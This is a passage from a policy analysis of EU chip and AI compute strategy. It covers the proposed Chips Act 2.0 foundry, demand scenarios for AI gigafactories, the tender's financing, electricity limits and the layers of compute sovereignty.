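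Intel's cancelled plant in Magdeburg is a closer test. The German government had promised about €10 billion towards two fabs for Intel's most advanced chips. Intel dropped the plan in July 2025, and its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave a lack of customer commitments as a main reason. Kleinhans had warned of this, but Intel was also losing money and had fallen behind TSMC. At the same time, it slowed construction in Ohio, close to the world's largest group of chip designers, so the shortage of European customers can't fully explain the cancellation.

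TSMC's joint venture in Dresden supports his view better. Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10 per cent of it, and its planned 28nm to 12nm processes suit cars and industrial machines. The fab had European customers before construction began. From late 2027 it is due to make roughly the kind of chip Kleinhans recommended. In 2021, though, he thought Intel was more likely to open its Irish fabs to other companies than TSMC was to build in the EU.

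Europe has done less about design. Its shared design platform was not due to open to users until the second half of 2026. A €300 million fund for chip and quantum start-ups ran out within two years, though Lotito notes that the evaluators did not check whether the companies it backed did better than those it turned down. Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026) reported that the EU put that sum into chip design start-ups in November 2026. By comparison, Nvidia spent almost $13 billion on research and development in its 2025 financial year.

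### The proposal for a Chips Act 2.0

The European Commission returned to the idea of a leading-edge fab in *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), its 3 June proposal for a law to replace the first act. The Commission gives the highest priority to an "open foundry" that would make AI chips and other advanced processors for different customers. The foundry would be the first site in the EU to combine leading-edge production with advanced packaging, and pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033. The Commission considered relying on foreign manufacturers to build such fabs but decided against it.

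Nine months earlier, when it asked for views on the first act, the Commission had written that Europe's strategic industries often need too few chips below 10nm to justify large investments. The new proposal is meant to address this by raising demand. It would set up a forum where chip buyers explain what they need, and it would help public authorities buy together. Authorities that buy equipment for critical infrastructure could ask where the chips come from and consider security of supply as well as price. In industries at particular risk, possibly including cars and data centres, the Commission could require companies to find a second supplier or keep stocks.

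These measures may not bring the new foundry many orders. Under the proposal, companies count as domestic if their home country has an agreement with the EU that opens public procurement. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have joined the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, so chips from Intel or TSMC could qualify. Bruegel adds that public buyers play a limited role in the chip market and that such rules are costly to administer.

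The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, also had doubts. It rejected the first version of the assessment in January 2026 and accepted a revised one in March, but still found too little in it about how the supply and demand measures would work together and about the risk of wasting money.

Faster permits are a more certain benefit, though a small one. Design and permits for an advanced fab take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing countries. The Commission estimates that this delay adds €625 million, or about 3 per cent, to the cost of a €20 billion plant. In the illustration above, running a fab half empty raises its fixed cost per wafer by 90 per cent.

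The proposal also moves some way towards SNV's position on monitoring. Companies would share supply chain data on their own platform, with about €70 million in support, and the Commission would map the industry's dependencies. But the proposal contains no budget for the foundry, whose funding depends on negotiations over the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. In November the chip industry's association, ESIA, asked for ring-fenced funds in its *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026).

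In early December 2026 the act was still a proposal and had gone to the European Parliament's industry committee. On 2 December the European Committee of the Regions' opinion, *Chips Act 2.0*, called for simpler procedures and less paperwork.

### Self-sufficiency or indispensability

France, Poland, Austria and Lithuania want European factories to meet at least part of Europe's demand for advanced chips. In January 2026 the European Parliament asked the Commission to put the design and production of AI chips at the centre of the new act. The best argument for making advanced chips in Europe is that if a war or blockade closed Taiwan's fabs, Europe's hold over lithography machines would not supply it with processors. There is also an industrial argument, since the European Parliamentary Research Service expects AI-related chips to make up more than 70 per cent of the market by 2030 (*Chips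 act 2.0*, 2026).

Bruegel calls leading-edge production in the EU unrealistic in the near future. Besides money, such production requires a dense network of suppliers and engineers with years of experience, which Taiwan and South Korea have little reason to share. Bruegel would rather make Europe indispensable by strengthening the equipment, materials and research that other countries can't replace. Those countries would then need Europe's cooperation, fear its retaliation and have their own reasons to keep it supplied.

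Many governments and companies agree at least in part. In September 2025 all 27 member states signed a declaration that called the 20 per cent target "unrealistic and too broad" and made indispensability one of three aims. Orgalim, an industry association, complained in *Chips Act 2 From Crisis to Strategic Vision* that policy had put too much emphasis on chips below 5nm, which make up a fraction of European demand.

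Being indispensable only helps Europe if it can decide to use its leverage. National governments decide on export licences, and Washington has repeatedly lobbied the Dutch government directly over ASML. Carrying out a threat to cut off China would also be expensive, because China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025. A European fab, however, would probably use American machines and design software, so American export rules could still cover its chips. The fab would therefore protect Europe much better against the loss of Taiwan than against a hostile government in Washington.

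AI has changed the chip market since Kleinhans wrote. World sales reached $796 billion in 2025, and the industry's forecasters expect them to almost double in 2026. But his argument depended on who designs the chips, and when a European data centre buys Nvidia processors, Nvidia chooses the foundry. The Commission's survey of industrial chip users got seven replies, so it still doesn't know how much leading-edge capacity European companies would use.

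A rough calculation suggests that European AI demand could not fill a large fab. About 60 chips the size of Nvidia's H100 fit on a wafer. Even if half of them were defective, the half-empty fab in the table would make nine million good chips a year, enough for 90 AI gigafactories, the EU's term for computing centres with about 100,000 such chips each. A smaller fab would need fewer orders, but it would have to recover the cost of developing its process from fewer wafers.

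The foundry would therefore need American customers, as it would have in 2021. The shortage of AI chips now gives them a better reason to try a new manufacturer. But they would have to commit years ahead, before anyone knows whether the foundry's process works or whether chips will still be scarce in the 2030s.

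## Demand scenarios for Europe's AI computing centres

The European foundry in the Chips Act 2.0 proposal would not start even pilot production before 2030. The EU wants large AI computing centres to open sooner, using foreign chips, and they need customers too. Hess and Sieker (2025) asked who those customers would be in *Built for Purpose?*. Julia Christina Hess works at interface, formerly SNV. She and Kleinhans wrote the 2022 paper on monitoring chip supplies. Felix Sieker works at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that published the study with interface.

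### How much computing power the EU plans

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 included two sizes of computing centre. The 19 smaller ones, called AI factories, are public supercomputers open to start-ups, small companies and researchers, each with up to 25,000 H100 equivalents. (One H100 equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, whatever chips the centre contains.) The plan also included five AI gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents, to train and run frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

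On paper that comes to 975,000 H100 equivalents, with 475,000 in the AI factories and 500,000 in the gigafactories. The AI factory figure is an upper limit. Even the most powerful one, JUPITER in Germany, has only about 24,000, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). The gigafactory figure changed in July 2026, when EuroHPC JU, through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers, invited bids for up to seven sites. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 for four of them and 100,000 for the other three, or 600,000 in all. For the first phase, EuroHPC JU requires only 25,000 H100 equivalents at a medium site and 40,000 at a large one.

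| Computing capacity | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| JUPITER, the largest AI factory | about 24,000 |
| Seven gigafactories, first phase | 220,000 |
| xAI's Colossus in Memphis, 2025 | 230,000 |
| Seven gigafactories, full size | 600,000 |
| xAI's planned extension of Colossus | 1,000,000 |

By Hess and Sieker's two figures for Colossus, one American company already had more computing power at one site in 2025 than all seven gigafactories need in their first phase. Other American sites were due to overtake it in 2026. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to reach 1.2 gigawatts (GW), enough to run about 800,000 H100s at Colossus's initial rate of electricity use per chip. In November 2026 SpaceX was seeking approval for an Arizona campus of up to 6 GW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

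Recent estimates put about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power in Europe. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commission expects the AI factories and gigafactories together to more than double the EU's total. If nobody else built anything, doubling would raise Europe's share to just under 10 per cent. But Colossus more than doubled in about a year, and the gigafactories will not open before 2028, so Europe may have to double its capacity just to keep its current share.

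### Who uses large clusters

Hess and Sieker thought the Commission had blamed Europe's weak position in AI on a lack of computing power without asking who would use more of it. They began with the companies that train very large models. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the first of which was OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. With three additions by Hess and Sieker, the list had 36 models in October 2025. American laboratories had trained 28 of them, and Mistral in Paris, the only European laboratory on the list, had trained two.

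The count is only a rough guide to who leads in AI. Many Chinese laboratories do not publish how much computing power they use, and Hess and Sieker called the evidence for one of their own additions suggestive but not conclusive. They also attributed Europe's low number partly to a shortage of talent and limited access to data, neither of which a gigafactory would fix.

They then divided the market into users and providers. A few AI laboratories need enormous clusters, while everyone else, from car suppliers to hospitals and universities, needs far less. The providers are hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs). Many neoclouds used to mine cryptocurrency and already had buildings with plenty of power and cooling.

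To see how clusters are matched with users, Hess and Sieker listed existing and planned clusters of more than 30,000 GPUs in the United States and Europe. Some laboratories build their own, as xAI did in Memphis. Others become the anchor customer of a cluster that somebody else builds, committing to use most or all of it. OpenAI has done this with Oracle in Texas and with the neocloud Nscale in Norway, and Mistral has done it with Fluidstack near Paris. The remaining clusters rent capacity on demand to many customers, as Nebius does with its cluster of 60,000 H100 equivalents in Finland.

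The list relies on public announcements, so many entries have no chip count, and some of the clusters may never open. It also gives two dates for xAI's million-chip extension, 2026 and 2029. The list is good evidence of how companies finance large clusters but much weaker evidence of future capacity.

### The two scenarios

In the first scenario, a gigafactory has one or a few anchor customers that train frontier models. This affects its design, because pre-training usually needs thousands of closely connected chips on one site. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. Hess and Sieker wanted the Commission to judge a bid for such a gigafactory by the customer it names and how firmly that customer has committed. They thought the scenario unlikely, since Mistral was the only European candidate and already had a partner.

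The second scenario combines many customers with low or moderate needs. Much of their work is adapting and running finished models, which can be spread over several smaller sites. Hess and Sieker considered this scenario more realistic for Europe, but a gigafactory serving these customers would probably no longer train frontier models. It would compete with the AI factories for customers and with the neoclouds on price, and neoclouds are often cheaper. Some neoclouds, including Nebius and Nscale, are also European, so being European would not be much of a selling point for the gigafactory.

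A gigafactory of this kind would therefore have to offer more than chips. Hess and Sieker suggested help for companies new to AI, ready-made software and ongoing support, perhaps with a focus on one industry, such as cars in Germany or health in Spain. They recommended that every bid estimate demand, with evidence such as letters of intent, and explain what the centre would offer that cloud companies do not. They also asked the EU to choose a goal that fits Europe's existing AI industry.

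These scenarios are business models, and neither includes an estimate of how many chips customers would rent. They can help identify a bad plan, such as a site designed for frontier training that has no laboratory signed up, but the Commission cannot use them to work out whether Europe's smaller customers would need 10,000 chips or 100,000. Hess and Sieker preferred the second scenario mainly because the first looked so unlikely, and they had little evidence that the combined demand of many small customers would match that of a large one.

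Since October 2025, companies have also made more use of AI models as agents that work on a task for hours, which takes far more computing power than answering a question. "Low to moderate" may already be too low for a company that gives such agents to all its programmers. The chip shortage that CNAS described in May 2026 suggests that demand has grown faster than many providers expected.

More AI use in Europe doesn't automatically bring customers to a European gigafactory. When a company in Munich pays for Anthropic's Claude, Anthropic decides which data centres run it. The gigafactory gets the business only if it rents space to American laboratories, or if European companies use its machines to run Mistral's models or freely available ones.

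### The tender and the money

The tender adds the state as an anchor customer, which neither scenario includes. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), private investors pay to build each gigafactory, at an estimated €4 billion to €5 billion or more, and the EU and national governments promise in advance to buy computing time. The EU's purchases may equal up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating governments must at least match them. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood calculated that if they match the EU's maximum exactly, the investors have to cover the remaining 66 per cent and the running costs.

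The EU describes this as a €30 billion programme, with €10 billion from public budgets. So far it has committed only €1 billion, which national governments should match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027, which the member states have not yet agreed on.

Bidders have to find customers for the rest of the capacity and show evidence such as letters of intent, much as Hess and Sieker recommended. Companies have been wary of the risk of not finding enough customers. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said the company would take part only if industry and government customers guaranteed demand.

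The tender also lets hyperscalers be anchor customers. This makes the first scenario more plausible than it looked in 2025, but with American companies in the role meant for a European laboratory. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, had asked EuroHPC to exclude groups in which non-European cloud companies hold a controlling position. The tender requires a coordinator under EU control, but it allows a hyperscaler to rent a large part of the site and sell services from it under its own rules.

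Bids for the large sites closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to finish their budgets and commit money. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected them to start operating within 18 months, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

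The bidders include telecoms companies, banks and governments as well as cloud providers. In September, *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026) described a Spanish group with Telefónica, Santander and the Catalan government as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported that a group including Nokia, Telia and Nscale wants to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

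### Electricity as a limit

Hess and Sieker treated a site's power capacity, the most electricity it can draw at once, as the limit on its size. A company can replace its chips with better ones, but it can't run more of them than its grid connection and cooling allow. Power figures also help outsiders judge a project, because they show how much capacity will be available at each stage of construction.

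Their list gives a rough idea of how much power a gigafactory would need. Sesterce, a French company, plans 250,000 H100 equivalents on 300 megawatts (MW), or 1.2 kilowatts each. The Norwegian site for OpenAI has 230 MW for 100,000 chips, or 2.3 kilowatts each. At these rates, a large gigafactory would need between 120 and 230 MW, and all seven at full size would need between 0.7 and 1.4 GW, about as much as OpenAI's Texas site. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, which would lower these figures.

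Europe as a whole can supply that much, but getting a connection of this size in one place within 18 months is difficult. Spreading a gigafactory over several countries, as the Nordic-Baltic group proposes, only partly helps, because the tender requires at least one site to reach full gigafactory scale.

### Four layers of compute sovereignty

Compute sovereignty means having access to AI computing power that no other state or foreign company can withhold. It depends on where a centre is located, who owns and runs it, who designs its chips and who makes them. The table applies these four layers to a gigafactory in Germany that has an EU-controlled operator and uses Nvidia chips that TSMC made in Taiwan.

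| Layer | Risk it removes | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Location: Germany | A foreign government can't seize the machines | An American operator would still have to obey US orders |
| Operator: EU-controlled | No foreign parent company can switch off the service | Foreign customers may control part of the capacity |
| Chip design: Nvidia | None | Washington can stop new chips and software support |
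| Chip manufacture: TSMC | None | War or a blockade could stop replacements |

The main gain is time for Europe to negotiate or find other suppliers. An American cloud company can cut off a European customer within hours if Washington tells it to. Chips already installed in Germany would keep running for years, though they would gradually break down and fall behind newer ones.

The US government would still have some influence over how the gigafactory uses its chips, because an operator that broke the November 2026 rules on renting to Chinese companies could lose access to future chips.

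Buying from several chip designers reduces some of the remaining risk. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, recommended it, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia. Having other suppliers would help if Nvidia raised its prices or ran short of chips. But all three companies are American, and TSMC makes AMD's AI chips as well as Nvidia's, so this would give Europe little extra protection against a US export ban or the loss of supply from Taiwan. Under the tender, the centres are expected to have a European software system within four years of opening, but bidders are only encouraged to use European-designed chips.

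The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act mostly concerns the first two layers. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform expects it to help triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Open Future pointed out that, according to the Commission's impact assessment, Amazon, Microsoft and Google often lease the new space because contracts with them pay back the investment sooner. If that continues, Europe will host far more computing power but control little of the increase.

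### Building ahead of demand

Supporters of early building can point out that nobody can build a gigafactory during a crisis, because construction takes at least 18 months and the chips may be impossible to buy by then. A computing centre also makes a better emergency reserve than a fab, because its operator can stop one customer's job and start a hospital's or a ministry's within hours, if its contracts allow it.

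A second argument, made by Harhoff and colleagues in 2018, is that companies and researchers go where the machines are. This is plausible for a laboratory like Mistral, but less so for the smaller companies in the second scenario. They can already rent GPUs in Europe from Nebius and others, and are unlikely to move abroad for something they use over the internet.

However, idle chips are expensive. If a gigafactory spends €3 billion on chips and servers and writes them off over five years, they lose €600 million in value every year, whether or not anyone uses them. Customers who arrive in the third year will compare its ageing chips with a neocloud's new ones. Hess and Sieker warned that if AI adoption slows, the neoclouds' huge expansion could lead to a price war that gigafactories would struggle to survive.

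In 2026 the H100, first sold in 2022, instead became more expensive to rent, so a half-empty gigafactory would probably have found customers. But the seven gigafactories will open in 2028 or later, and the current shortage is weak evidence of what prices will be by then.

A gigafactory's land, building and grid connection take longest to arrange and keep their value for decades, while its chips age faster. The EU could therefore prepare the sites early at little risk and add chips as customers sign up. The tender's small first phase partly follows this approach. Adding chips later offers less protection in a crisis, however, because the EU might be unable to equip the sites if the US government or a blockade had stopped the supply of chips.
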